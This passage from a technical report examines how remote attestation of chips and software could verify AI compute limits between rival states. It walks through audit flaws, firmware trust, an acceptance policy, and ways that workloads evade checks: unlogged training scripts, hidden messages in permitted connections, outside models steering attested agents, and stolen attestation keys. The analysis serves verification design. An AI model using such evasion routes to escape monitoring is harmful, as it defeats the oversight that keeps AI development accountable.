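Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems, partly fixed four and left eight lower-severity ones unfixed. The auditors did not test physical attacks or review AMD's and NVIDIA's firmware.

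### Secret code and builds that do not match

At the time of the audit, outsiders could not rebuild Meta's VM image from source, and Meta's engineers compiled its boot firmware by hand. Hess and colleagues imagined an engineer replacing this firmware with a version that checks only the first 4 bytes of a 32-byte hash. An attacker would then need only about 4.3 billion (2³²) attempts to produce a malicious startup file that passes, which is feasible on ordinary computers. The altered firmware would behave normally in tests, and Meta might approve its new measurement as part of a legitimate update. A reviewer could spot such a change in source code but would easily miss it in a compiled file.

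Meta has since automated its builds and recorded the source or hash of each binary, but its images were still not fully reproducible when the auditors checked the fixes. The auditors also recommended that engineers from two separate teams approve each new measurement. In an agreement between two states, each state could supply one of the teams.

If a build does not reproduce, the teams can compare their files byte by byte, which may be enough when only a few dates differ. They can also rely on a trusted builder, a service that compiles the code and signs a statement linking the source to the result. Gloria Z gives GitHub Actions as an example. GitHub belongs to Microsoft, so a rival of the United States might prefer a computer that both states have inspected, with both teams present during the build. Neither team could check the result by repeating the build at home, though.

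The inspected party may also refuse to show its rival the source code of its inference software. It could let foreign engineers read the code in a closed room, or ask a third country to review it. Without any review, a matching hash shows only that the same unknown program ran each time. The states could still publish the logging program and keep the secret software at a lower privilege level, where it cannot change the log.

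Model weights may be easier to keep secret. Gloria Z suggests that secrecy may do little harm if weights are only numbers in a calculation, though she is unsure whether reviewers can judge the software with an incomplete view of it. But WhatsApp's original model files used the pickle format, which can run code when loaded. Meta switched to software that does not load pickle files, and an agreement that allowed secret weights would need a similar rule.

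### Firmware values from the chip maker

The two states usually can't rebuild a chip's firmware, so they depend on the chip's maker for the expected hashes or version numbers. A genuine release can still be flawed or designed to deceive, so the inspecting party should save the values for each release and keep its own list of approved versions. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which Meta downloads NVIDIA's values in advance and its VM accepts only the GPU and switch firmware versions that Meta uses. If the check fails, the VM shuts down.

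The firmware list and the logging-software list should have different signing keys. In the framework by Spina and colleagues, customers cannot override values set by the platform's vendor, and separate keys are one way to enforce this. In the two-state case, the maker's key would work only for firmware, and the logging software would need both states' signatures. A government that controlled the maker could still get malicious firmware signed, but it could not use the maker's key to approve a false logging program.

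A verifier also needs to check that the reported firmware version is true. The WhatsApp app originally relied on the version stated in AMD's attestation report, so old, compromised firmware could have reported a newer version. AMD also states the version in the certificate for the chip's signing key, which compromised firmware can't forge. The app now checks the certificate and enforces a minimum version.

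### The maker's service or an independent verifier

Anyone who relies on NVIDIA's or Intel's online verification service lets the manufacturer judge its own chips. Spina and colleagues do not consider this generally worse than other arrangements, but an inspecting party has good reasons to run its own verifier.

| | Maker's online service | Inspecting party's own verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Who compares the measurements | The maker | The inspecting party |
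| Firmware values | The maker's current values | Saved copies of the maker's values |
| How a dishonest maker could interfere | Report a pass for a chip that failed | Sign dishonest firmware or certify a false key |
| If the maker's service stops | No results | Checks continue with saved values |
| Work for the inspecting party | Little | Writing, testing and updating the software |

Verifiers are easy to get wrong. Five of the eight high-severity findings at WhatsApp were missing checks. The app did not require a fresh report or compare the firmware version with the certificate. It accepted any genuine AMD processor, including one outside Meta's data centers, and it accepted software listed only in an unmonitored test log. The VM did not check its GPU's attestation at all, so a device posing as a GPU could have copied users' data. Meta has fixed four of these and partly fixed the one about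 AMD processors. Two states could reduce the risk of such mistakes by each writing a verifier and running both on the same evidence.

An outside organization could also run the verifier. Help Net Security's *DigiCert brings independent trust validation to confidential computing environments* reports that DigiCert, which issues digital certificates, will independently attest to systems in Google's cloud. DigiCert is American, so China might not consider it neutral, but an international body could fill the same role.

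### A sample acceptance policy

The policy below is an illustration for the site with 10,000 GPUs. The two states would have to negotiate the actual deadlines.

| Result | Workload records | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match: every measurement is on the current list | The inspecting party accepts that approved software wrote them | None |
| Known outdated version: the measurement is on an earlier list | It accepts them for 21 days after a routine update, or 7 days after a fix for a serious flaw | After the deadline, it counts the GPU time as unaccounted for |
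| Unknown value: the signature is valid, but the measurement is on no list | It holds them and provisionally counts the GPU time as unaccounted for | The inspected party has 3 days to supply the files and settings that produced the value. If both teams reproduce it and find it harmless, the records count. If not, inspectors may visit |
| No answer | It counts the GPU time as unaccounted for | The verifier keeps sending challenges. The inspected party has 24 hours to explain, and inspectors may visit after 3 days |

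Inspectors may also visit immediately if unaccounted time exceeds 140,000 GPU-hours in any 12 months. This limit is about half the roughly 278,000 GPU-hours needed to reach MIRI's strict threshold at peak speed.

If all 10,000 GPUs stopped answering, the site would reach the limit in 14 hours, long before the three-day deadline.

The limit is tight even for an honest operator. If 500 GPUs fail in a year and each repair takes an eight-GPU host offline for a day, repairs alone use 500 × 8 × 24 = 96,000 GPU-hours. The inspected party would need a way to have some of these hours credited back, perhaps by providing evidence that the hosts were switched off.

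### Update deadlines and innocent mismatches

A 21-day deadline gives the operator time to update about 60 of its 1,250 hosts a day. After the audit, Meta also made its VM images expire after three weeks. Gloria Z would allow no delay, because she considers machines with older firmware insecure as soon as a patch for a known flaw exists. A phone can follow that rule by using another server. Under it, every host at the inspected site would become unaccounted for on the day of the patch, and the site would exceed its annual limit within 14 hours. But during a seven-day delay, the inspected party could use a publicly known flaw to falsify its records. The inspecting party might ask to have more of the declared jobs rerun during that week.

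The inspecting party also needs deadlines for reviewing new versions. Without them, it could force its rival to keep running software with a known flaw for months. Meta releases a new base image for its VMs every week, which is probably too fast for a joint review. The states could plan a release every few months, with an emergency procedure for security fixes.

Showing a rival the code for an emergency fix may reveal a flaw that the inspected party has not yet repaired everywhere. Meta has a related problem with fixes that its suppliers have not yet made public. It may withhold the affected software from researchers, typically for up to 90 days, but its base images expire within weeks, so an image could go out of use before any outsider examined it. Hess and colleagues recommended that an independent reviewer examine such changes and publish the result. Alternatively, the inspected party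 could send its rival a hash of the source code, install the fix immediately, and reveal the code within 30 days.

The inspected party can often prove that an unknown measurement has a harmless cause, because nobody can construct a harmless file to match a hash that the chip has already reported. For example, if a technician gave a VM 16 virtual processors instead of 8, both teams can calculate the measurement for that setting and see that it matches. A damaged file is harder to explain if the disk has changed since, so the policy should require the operator to leave the disk untouched until both teams have finished.

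Spina and colleagues stop trusting a machine as soon as they find any mismatch in its firmware or installed software. That suits a company protecting its data, because cutting off a healthy server does it little harm. A false accusation between states could do much more harm, so the sample policy holds the records and asks for an explanation first. The held time counts toward the limit from the start, so an operator can't gain uncounted computing time by staging mistakes.

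An honest operator can avoid most mismatches by submitting new values before installing an update and trying the update on one host first. If a mistake on that host took three days to resolve, it would use 576 GPU-hours of the annual limit.

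## What an attested code hash does not reveal about an AI agent

Suppose server 12 at the inspected site gets the best possible result under the acceptance policy. Every measurement is on the current list, nobody has broken the chips, and engineers from both states have read the software's source code. The inspecting party then knows which programs the server started with, but it knows little about what the server did if those programs run an AI agent.

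An AI agent is a program that gives a language model a task and carries out the actions the model requests, such as searching for a document or running code. It returns the results to the model, which requests the next action, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. The program can stay the same for months. Almost everything that distinguishes one job from another reaches the program as data after the launch measurement.

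### What arrives after the measurement

An agent receives its task in a text prompt. The same software processes every prompt, so the prompt does not change the code hash. While it works, the agent also takes in retrieved documents and the results of its tools, such as a database query. Spina and colleagues note that traditional attestation of program files does not cover the origin of retrieved documents. They also consider malicious prompts beyond the reach of infrastructure attestation. An instruction hidden in a web page can redirect an agent without altering its code.

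The model's weights may also be loaded after the code is measured. They can exceed 100 GB, so operators have good reason to keep them out of the VM image. The same attested program can then load an approved model and later switch to a different one.

The model that directs an agent may not run on the attested server. Gloria Z describes a user who runs a personal agent inside one of Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and checks that the enclave contains exactly the software she chose. That software sends its prompts to Anthropic's Claude, which runs outside the enclave. The attestation is correct, but it covers only the program that relays messages, not the model that decides what to do. Gloria Z uses the example to show a limit on privacy, but under an agreement the same arrangement would let a server pass every check while a model at an undeclared site directed its work.

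### Unreviewed programs under an approved interpreter

The kernel can hash a compiled program before running it. Python, the main language of AI research, instead uses an interpreter, a fixed program that reads a script as text and runs it. The kernel measures the interpreter when it starts, but the script is only a file that the interpreter reads, like a photograph opened in an image viewer.

Measurement rules can cover script files too, but an agent can run code without saving it to a file, by passing it from the model's reply straight to the interpreter in memory. Spina and colleagues warn that file measurements may miss both scripts that a program loads while running and code that it generates.

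Even if the VM hashed every script, the hashes would not appear on any approved list, because the scripts did not exist when the two states approved the software. If each of the site's 1,250 hosts ran an agent that wrote 20 scripts an hour, the site would produce 600,000 new programs a day, too many for a joint review held every few months to keep up with.

An approved hash reveals much less about what an interpreter will do than about what a program with one narrow job will do. Engineers can read the source of a program that adds up invoices and learn everything it will ever do, but an interpreter given the right script can do anything that the VM's permissions and hardware allow.

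This matters more as AI systems write more of the code. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. That figure covers only merged code, which people can go back and read. An agent running experiments also writes scripts that it uses once and deletes. Under an agreement that restricts automated AI research, those scripts may be the restricted activity.

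The two states could require the interpreter to run only scripts that both have signed, but then the agent could not run code it wrote itself, even for permitted work. A site that does only inference could accept this more easily, because its models could still write code for customers to run on their own computers. The experiments might then take place at a customer's site, with server 12 hosting the outside model.

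### Two runs with the same measurements

On Monday, an agent on server 12 has to evaluate a finished model, K. It writes a script that asks K 2,000 questions about dangerous chemistry and counts how many K answers, which the agreement permits. On Tuesday, the agent has to make small models learn faster. It writes a script that trains a small model 40 times, each time with a different version of the training method, and picks the best version. The agreement forbids this.

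The agent uses model M on both days, and both runs use the same eight GPUs from 09:00 to 15:00. The launch measurement, firmware versions and GPU measurements are identical. The nonces differ, as they always do, but contain no information about the work. If the workload record lists only the software, the chips, the hours and model M, the two entries differ only in their dates.

A limit on total computation would not catch Tuesday's run either. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. If each small model has 100 million parameters and trains on 2 billion tokens, the total is

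6 × 10^8 × (2 × 10^9) × 40 = 4.8 × 10^19 operations

Eight GPUs, each running at 40 percent of a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, need 15,000 seconds, or a little over four hours, to perform about 4.8 × 10^19 operations. MIRI's strict threshold of 10^24 operations is about 20,000 times higher.

More detailed records could distinguish the two runs. In the table, "forward pass" means running a model on an input without changing its weights.

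| Extra record | Monday | Tuesday | Who or what vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Score model K on these questions" | "Make small models learn faster" | The logging program, for the wording but not the motive |
| Documents and tool results | A fixed set of questions | Papers on training, and results of earlier attempts | The logging program, for what arrived; the publisher's signature, if there is one, for where it came from |
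| Code the agent wrote | A script that counts answers | A script that trains models | The measured interpreter, if it saves all code before running it |
| Weights | K, with the same hash before and after | 40 new sets of weights | The logging program, for the hashes; both states, for the list of approved models |
| GPU programs | Forward passes | Forward passes and weight updates | The GPU driver inside the VM |
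| Requests to outside models | None | Perhaps requests for advice | The logging program, for the messages; the other site's own attestation, for which model replied |
| Output | A score | A better training method | The logging program, if nothing can leave by another route |

Most of these records depend on software running on the inspected party's own machine. The exceptions are a publisher's signature, another site's attestation and the two states' list of models.

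Even complete and accurate records may not show what a run was for. Suppose researchers at another site have trained K with a new method and want to use Monday's score to test whether the method made K more capable. The evaluation is then part of forbidden research, although nothing on server 12 looks different. The two states could avoid some of these disputes by basing the rule on events that a machine can record, such as weight updates, but Monday's run would then comply whatever its purpose.

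### Attesting behavior

The approved software on server 12 worked as designed on both days. The measurement identifies the code, but the machine's behavior also depends on its inputs, so a secure machine can behave in ways that its launch state does not reveal.

Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004) made a similar argument in *Semantic Remote Attestation*. A remote party wants to know whether a program obeys a security policy, they argued, but attestation by hash shows only which program is running. The party has to trust the vendor about how the program behaves. They proposed checking that behavior with a trusted language virtual machine, which runs portable code such as Java bytecode rather than imitating a whole computer, and they built a prototype.

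1. The operating system attests to the Java virtual machine and its standard libraries by hash, in the usual way.
2. The remote party sends over a small checking program, called a protocol watcher.
3. The Java virtual machine shows the watcher each network message that the application sends.
4. The watcher tests the messages against the policy and informs the remote party.

The researchers tried this on a simplified file-sharing network, in which computers could misreport their addresses or the files they held. The watcher checked that each computer gave its own address and that any file it offered existed. The test computers exchanged 5,000 messages in 9.5 to 10.2 seconds, whether or not the watcher was running. The checks were simple and the network accounted for most of the time, so this result does not predict how much a watcher would slow an AI workload. The researchers had no trusted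 hardware, so their chain of certificates began at the operating system.

Semantic attestation would add evidence about server 12's inputs and actions, which a launch measurement lacks. A watcher could look for calls to the library functions that update weights, and would find them on Tuesday but not on Monday. But a script can avoid those functions by doing the arithmetic itself. It can even train a small model with only forward passes, by changing the weights at random and keeping the changes that reduce errors. This method is slow, but it shows that training is hard to define as a list of forbidden calls.

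The method also relies on portable code, which contains more information about a program's structure than machine code does. Haldar and colleagues said that machine code could not be attested in this way. AI workloads do most of their arithmetic in compiled GPU programs, so a verifier would probably learn more about the Python script that coordinates those programs than about the computation they perform.

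Under an agreement, the watcher would also create a political problem, because it would be a rival's program running next to the inspected party's models. Engineers from both states would have to review it in advance, like the rest of the software. The trusted computing base would also have to include the Java virtual machine, or its equivalent for Python, since a flaw there could hide messages from the watcher.

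### Certifying a property

Also in 2004, Sadeghi and Stüble, in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, proposed attesting what a configuration offers instead of what it contains. Ideally the hardware would work out a system's properties by itself. They thought this difficult or impossible in practice, so they gave the task to a third party that both sides trust. It examines a configuration *S* and signs a certificate that *S* has the property *P*:

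certificate = Sign(third party's key; *S*, *P*)

For server 12, *P* might be "saves every script before running it." The chip, or software on the same machine, checks that the certificate matches the measured configuration and then attests only to *P*.

In another version, the verifier does not have to trust the software that makes this translation. The machine gives a zero-knowledge proof that the chip's signature and the third party's certificate are both valid, that they refer to the same configuration, that the certified property is the requested one, and that the nonce is correct. The verifier learns nothing else about the configuration.

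The inspected party would gain most from this method. It would no longer have to send its rival a daily list of firmware versions. It could also switch to another certified version without changing what the inspecting party sees.

The inspecting party could no longer reject a particular version it distrusts. It would depend on the third party's evaluation, and on the third party withdrawing the certificate if someone later found a bug. Sadeghi and Stüble considered short validity periods a simple but unsatisfying answer to that problem.

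Certifying an agent's configuration would not distinguish Monday's run from Tuesday's, because both start from the same configuration and so have the same certificate. An evaluator could not honestly certify that this configuration never improves a training method, because it can do so whenever someone gives it the right prompt. The evaluator could certify only that the software keeps certain records or blocks certain actions.

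### Checking the machine while it runs

The framework by Spina and colleagues comes from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, and two companies. Their May 2026 draft divides evidence into three layers. The platform and software image layers largely overlap with the measurements already described. The runtime layer adds repeated checks, every 60 seconds by default.

One group of checks covers the kernel. Software inside the VM hashes the tables that direct requests to the kernel, compares the loaded modules with an approved list, and may examine the kernel's memory in more depth. The other group covers applications, recording which programs start and which outside connections they attempt, and comparing both with approved lists. It can also compare each program's pattern of requests to the kernel with its normal one. The result is a pass, an alert or a failure. Operators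 can use alerts to refine the approved patterns before enforcing them.

These checks would catch some events that a launch measurement misses, such as an agent starting an unexpected program or contacting an unlisted server. For AI workloads, the draft adds a signed list of permitted document sources and a hash of the files that contain safety rules and standing instructions. It leaves changes in a model's behavior to outside monitoring tools and defers the format of that evidence to a later version.

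Spina and colleagues also describe what the checks can miss. An attacker with enough access can attach hooks to kernel functions without changing the tables that the basic checks hash. An adversary who stays within the approved pattern triggers no alert, and permitted connections can carry hidden data. Tuesday's run might therefore pass, because it starts the same Python interpreter as Monday's and needs no unusual connection. The runs differ mostly on the GPU, where the draft says evidence of behavior depends on manufacturers' tools that nobody has yet standardized.

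The framework would also need different rules for an agreement between two states. In the draft, the application's operator sets the approved patterns, but under such an agreement the operator is the inspected party. Both states would have to approve the patterns and agree on a deadline for ending the trial period. Without a deadline, the inspected party could collect alerts indefinitely without consequences.

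Checks every minute on 1,250 hosts would produce 1.8 million results a day. The draft recommends treating a host as failed after two missed intervals and replacing any failed machine with a fresh one. At the inspected site, a network fault lasting a few minutes could force the operator to restart every VM, and each restart would need a new logging key. An agreement would need longer intervals or a way to excuse short faults.

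### What the approved software can record for itself

A supporter of attestation could reply that the approved software can fill most of these gaps by hashing weights, recording inputs, saving each script before the interpreter runs it, and blocking any tool that bypasses the log. Since the measurement covers this software, the inspecting party can confirm that these rules are in place. How much this helps depends on the gap.

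Checking that an agent runs an approved model is the easiest case. Spina and colleagues think hashing the model's weights at startup would take too long, so they would encrypt the weights in a way that reveals tampering and check them during decryption. That protects a company's model from outsiders, but an inspected party that holds the encryption key can encrypt any model. The two states therefore need a hash of the weights themselves to compare with their list of approved models. At 2 GB per second, hashing 400 GB of weights takes 200 seconds, which is a small delay for a model that then runs for days.

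Weights that a script creates are harder to track because the logging program has to find them. Tuesday's script could keep its 40 small models in memory under misleading names and never save them as files. Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem. Even if trustworthy system software can see the GPU programs and the memory, someone still has to work out what the code does and where the models and data are, despite any attempt to disguise them. In early 2025, they wrote that most of the problems on their list were receiving little or no research.

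Recording prompts and scripts preserves their exact wording, but somebody has to judge them, and the inspected party will not want to send its customers' text to a rival. Gloria Z suggests that attested software could make every request pass through safety filters and audit logging, so that nobody has to collect users' chats. Under an agreement, an approved model inside the VM could check each prompt and script and output only whether it appeared to break the rule. If the model wrongly flagged one in a thousand requests, the inspecting party would get 1,000 false alarms for every million requests a day. The model could also miss forbidden work described in harmless terms.

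Blocking unlogged connections closes the obvious route to an outside model, but messages could still be hidden inside permitted connections. A cable's capacity limits how much data anyone can take out, as Gloria Z points out, but a slower cable would not stop hidden messages. At one million bits per second, copying 400 GB of weights would take 37 days, while a 10 KB reply from an outside model would arrive in less than a tenth of a second.

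With all these measures, the inspecting party no longer has to trust the operator's description of each job, but it does have to trust that the approved software recognizes every job and records it properly. Spina and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their design, where a checking program with the wrong settings could sign false passes. They recommend measuring the program's settings too, which would reveal a change to the settings but not a mistake in settings that both states had approved.

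The logging software also has to resist tampering by the agent. If it runs in the same VM as the agent's scripts, a script that exploits a kernel flaw can alter the log before the software signs it. Baker and colleagues note that Linux has millions of lines of code and that researchers have found more than 1,000 security flaws in it in recent years. They are more hopeful about small hypervisors, which have tens of thousands of lines, and about a narrow operating system that mathematicians or automated tools might be able to prove correct. Such proofs are still slow and hard to produce for complex software.

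The split between privilege levels suggested for secret inference software could also help here, if every prompt, script and network message has to pass through a small logging program at the higher level. But the GPU driver is large, and if it stays at the agent's level, the logging program cannot directly monitor what the GPUs are doing. Moving the driver to the higher level would let the program monitor more, but would also put much more code where a flaw could corrupt the log.

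If the logging software misses one way of running a workload, the attestation reports stay valid and the hash chain stays intact, so neither would show the failure. The two states would have to look for such mistakes before approving the software. Each could run it on its own computers and write scripts that try to train a model without leaving a record. If a script succeeded, the states would have to withhold approval until the engineers fixed the flaw.

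## Who made the chips and who holds them

Reviewing the logging software is no use if someone can forge the chip's signature. Commercial attestation assumes that the chip manufacturer is honest and that nobody with physical access to the machine will mount a serious attack. A company that rents servers from a well-known cloud provider can usually accept both assumptions. Both are harder to accept in an agreement between rivals, because the manufacturer may belong to one side and the inspected party keeps the machines in its own building.

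What each state has to fear from the manufacturer depends on whose chips the site uses.

| Site | Chips | Inspecting party's fear | Inspected party's fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| In China | American | Little from the manufacturer | Hidden access to the chips, or withdrawn certificates |
| In the United States | American | False certificates | Little from the manufacturer |
| In China | Chinese | False certificates | Little from the manufacturer |

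### How a chip gets its identity

A chip's identity depends on the secret fused into it at the factory and on the manufacturer's certificate for the matching public key. On NVIDIA's H100, only the security processor, SEC2, can read the secret, according to Gu and colleagues. Verifiers get the certificate from the chip or over the internet, through a service such as NVIDIA's public Device Identity Services.

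The certificate is a signed file, so a manufacturer can produce one without a chip. A government could order its chip maker to certify a key pair that an official generated on a laptop. The laptop could then sign a report stating that a genuine processor has launched the approved logging software, and the signature, certificates, nonce and measurements would all pass verification. Gloria Z calls the origin of the keys the hardest part of the technology to accept.

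The possible damage depends on which secret someone misuses and whether the verifier accepts only keys from chips on a fixed list for the site.

| Secret | What its holder can forge | Effect of a fixed list |
|---|---|---|
| One chip's attestation key | Reports from that chip | Confines the forgery to that chip |
| One chip's fused secret | The same, and often reports signed with the chip's later keys | Confines the forgery to that chip |
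| The manufacturer's certificate-signing key | Reports from any number of invented chips | Exposes the invented chips |
| The manufacturer's firmware-signing key | Dishonest firmware that genuine chips will run | None |

A list of chips protects against invented ones only if the two states compile it from chips they have physically counted. Even then, it does not help if the manufacturer kept copies of the secrets in real chips. The states should ask AMD in particular whether it has kept copies, because it certifies a new signing key for each chip whenever the firmware version changes. Unless the chip sends AMD its new public key, AMD must know enough about the chip's secret to calculate the key itself.

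### The H20 dispute

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking functions in exported chips. It also said American AI experts had called NVIDIA's location-tracking and remote-shutdown technology mature. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

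NVIDIA denied the allegation. In a blog post on August 5, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's GPUs have no backdoors or kill switches and should not have them, because hackers could exploit them too. He cited the Clipper chip as a warning. The US National Security Agency developed it in the 1990s with a deliberate backdoor to voice messages. Privacy concerns and weaknesses in the technology kept it from wide use, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

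Later in August, news organizations reported that Chinese authorities had discouraged companies from buying the H20, and that NVIDIA had asked suppliers to pause work on the chip. In December, Reuters reported that NVIDIA had built software that could estimate a chip's location. The software used the GPUs' confidential-computing features, and customers could choose whether to install it.

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Within 180 days of becoming law, the bill as introduced would require a way to verify the location of export-controlled chips. Checking a chip's location and checking its workload records both depend on a key that the owner cannot read, and O'Gara and colleagues list protecting that key from the owner as an open question for location checks. A Chinese buyer could therefore reasonably see a feature meant to make workload records trustworthy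 as a way for the United States to track the buyer's chips.

Attestation cannot settle the dispute, because a valid report from an H20 shows that the chip runs firmware signed by NVIDIA, and the Chinese regulator suspects both that firmware and the circuits beneath it. NVIDIA supplies firmware for the H20's confidential-computing mode, so Chinese sites might have to produce workload records on a chip their own regulator has questioned.

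With Chinese accelerators, the United States would have to rely on a rival's manufacturer. Huawei's published design for its Ascend chips does not specify who would certify their keys. The United States has restricted exports to Huawei since 2019 and would be unlikely to accept keys certified only by the company.

Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest designer could also understate a chip's speed. If the true speed were twice the declared one, a hidden 1 percent of the site could reach MIRI's strict threshold in 58 days instead of 116. To detect this, they suggest comparing new chips with known ones, or examining the circuits and measuring the clock speed.

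### What the makers leave out of scope

A threat model is a manufacturer's statement of which attacks a product should resist. AMD excludes physical attacks from the threat model for SEV-SNP. Intel writes that when the attacker has physical capabilities, its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality and no protection against tampering or replay. For NVIDIA's GPUs, Gu and colleagues exclude both denial of service and attacks that open the chip package. Under an agreement, denial of service would leave gaps in the records.

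SecurityWeek reported that in 2025 researchers with physical access extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel and AMD server processors. Both makers treat such attacks as out of scope, and AMD does not plan to provide mitigations. Intel had declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalog of security flaws, for two earlier physical attacks, and *TEE.fail* (2025) did not change the company's position.

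An acceptance policy based on firmware versions can still accept a processor whose key has been stolen, because the processor can run the newest firmware and match every reference value. The sample policy's seven-day deadline for installing a serious fix never starts, because there is no fix to install.

Chip makers sometimes mitigate attacks that their threat models exclude. According to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, researchers found another attack on SEV-SNP that requires physical access. AMD considered it out of scope but released mitigations for several generations of server processors in December 2025. An agreement would need to make such mitigations a contractual duty, since a manufacturer could otherwise decline to provide them next time.

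Commercial customers rely on guarded buildings for the remaining physical protection. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention restricted entry and vetted technicians as ordinary measures in a data center. Intel advises relying parties to understand how well a platform is physically protected, and notes that owners can use certificates to show which platforms they control. A cloud customer may be reassured that a server is in a reputable company's building. The same evidence would give the inspecting party less reassurance, because the building would belong to the party with the most reason to attack the server.

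### When the inspected party owns the building

The inspected party has time and spare chips to practice tampering on, and its own guards will not interrupt. But it wants to avoid being caught, a situation that O'Gara and colleagues, following an earlier classification, call a covertly adversarial context. Measures that reveal tampering can therefore deter the inspected party even if they do not prevent tampering, provided that someone checks for the evidence.

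A fixed list of device keys also makes the attack take more work. One stolen processor key covers one host with eight GPUs, which would need about four years at peak speed to reach MIRI's strict threshold. An attacker with 13 stolen keys, covering 104 GPUs, would reach it in 111 days, but each extra attack gives inspectors another chance to find traces.

The inspected party may have owned the chips for years before it signed the agreement. If it extracted the keys in that time, inspectors who seal the machines later will find nothing wrong. New certificates for the same keys would not help either, because the party would still have the keys.

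Baker and colleagues list six reasons to doubt the security features in AI chips. Two of them, untrusted supply chains and untrusted operating environments, correspond to the two assumptions that are harder to rely on under an agreement.

| Challenge | What Baker and colleagues report | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed track record | Researchers have repeatedly defeated leading companies' features, although iPhones have become much harder to break into | Years of outside testing |
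| Weak security practices | Chip companies rarely invite leading outside laboratories to attack their products | Open designs, and paid attacks by both states' experts |
| Performance against security | Protections can slow a chip or delay its release | A small, separate security component |
| Untrusted supply chains | A designer or manufacturer could add hidden functions | Open designs, several certifiers and chip inspection |
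| Untrusted operating environments | The operator controls the building and the network | Enclosures and cameras |
| Flaws that nobody can repair | Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion | Replacement of only the most exposed parts |

Baker and colleagues also write that leading AI chips lack a component dedicated entirely to security. That seems too strong for the H100, because Gu and colleagues describe SEC2 as a processor designed specifically for confidential computing. The H100 has some separation, but its firmware is closed, so outsiders cannot judge how well the separation works.

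### Open designs for the root of trust

Gloria Z names OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square as projects producing open designs for security hardware. Anyone, including engineers from both states, can read the circuit descriptions. OpenTitan is mainly a design for a separate security chip, while chip designers can build Caliptra into a larger processor. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Caliptra in 2022.

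Open designs are already used in some commercial products, including Chromebooks. Outsiders also test them more readily. A specialist told Baker and colleagues that one hardware security laboratory does 90 percent of its attack testing on open-source systems, because they are easier to study and their developers respond better. But Baker and colleagues say that leading AI chips still need to adopt open, highly vetted security designs. Such a design has to be built into the chip from the start, so it cannot protect the 10,000 GPUs already at the site.

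Even with an open design, the two states have to trust the factory to build it as published. They also have to confirm that the rest of the chip uses the open component. As Baker and colleagues point out, that component could be a decoy while another circuit performs its function.

Chip companies may resist publishing designs that competitors could copy or attackers could study. O'Gara and colleagues suggest revealing how the security mechanism works and keeping the rest of the chip secret. That would protect the designs of NVIDIA's computing circuits but would not resolve suspicions that those circuits contain a backdoor.

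### More than one certifier

Several parties could certify each chip, so that all of them would have to cooperate to issue a false certificate. DigiCert's service for Google Cloud, which Help Net Security says the companies developed over a year, is an early commercial version of this approach. It complements the provider's attestation, so customers presumably still depend on the keys that the chip maker installed.

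If the manufacturer knows a chip's secret, extra signatures on the certificate make no difference. A stronger arrangement would let each state contribute to the secret itself. At installation, the chip could combine its own secret *u* with a random number from each state, *a* and *b*:

*s* = H(*u* ‖ *a* ‖ *b*)

The chip would calculate its key pair from *s*, and both teams would record the public key. Neither a manufacturer that knew only *u* nor a state that knew only its own number could calculate the private key. Existing GPUs would probably need new hardware or firmware to do this. A dishonest chip could ignore *a* and *b* and use a key that its manufacturer already knew, so the states would still have to inspect the circuits.

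Gloria Z suggests that physically unclonable functions could remove the need to trust whoever supplies the keys. These circuits turn tiny, random manufacturing differences into a secret that nobody chose, so the factory can avoid copying one into the chip. But somebody still has to certify that the resulting public key came from a real chip, and a malicious circuit could leak the secret after producing it.

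Firmware also needs more than one signature. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could reject updates to governance mechanisms unless several countries had approved them. Each country could then stop another from making a change secretly, but could also block an urgent repair.

### Opening a sample of chips

Engineers can check for hidden circuits by taking some chips apart. They remove one layer at a time, photograph each with an electron microscope, reconstruct the circuit, and compare it with the design the manufacturer disclosed. The semiconductor industry already reconstructs circuits this way in fault investigations and patent disputes.

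The number of chips they need depends on how many the manufacturer altered. The table assumes that the site has 10,000 GPUs, that an examination always finds an alteration, and that each GPU costs $30,000. It excludes the cost of the examinations.

| Altered chips | Random sample for a 95% chance of finding one | Value of the destroyed chips |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 1 | $30,000 |
| 1,000 | 29 | $870,000 |
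| 100 | 294 | $8.8 million |
| 10 | 2,588 | $78 million |

Inspecting a sample of chips is a good way to find a backdoor built into every H20, but it is likely to miss one built into only a few chips meant for a particular site. It is also a poor way to detect a stolen key, because a chip may look the same after someone has read its key.

A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, with features a few nanometers across. To save time, Baker and colleagues suggest examining each layer on a different copy of the chip, which could destroy 100 GPUs worth $3 million in one examination. This method suits a backdoor present in every chip, but it could miss one present in only a few, because the layer that would reveal it might come from a normal chip. Engineers could instead examine only the root of trust and the read-only memory that holds the first code to run.

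Baker and colleagues still list automatically comparing a scanned layout with the design description as an open research problem. O'Gara and colleagues add that hidden circuits are getting harder to find as chips grow more complex. China can already take apart the H20s it owns, but without NVIDIA's design it would struggle to tell whether an unfamiliar circuit was a backdoor. Even if a chip matched its disclosed design perfectly, the inspecting country would still have to trust that design, which could itself include a harmful function.

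### Enclosures, seals and cameras

A tamper-evident enclosure lets an inspector see quickly whether someone has opened it. For the site with 10,000 GPUs, the two states could seal each of the 1,250 hosts and inspect 25 at random every month. If the inspected party had opened 13 of the 1,250, each visit would have a 23 percent chance of finding at least one. The cumulative chance would be about 65 percent after four visits, roughly when the 104 misreported GPUs in those hosts could reach the threshold, and 96 percent after a year. The inspecting party may therefore want to examine more hosts in the first months. These figures assume that the seals never fail and that nobody can replace a broken one unnoticed.

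A more ambitious enclosure would respond to an intrusion by itself. O'Gara and colleagues describe a design whose wall forms part of the key.

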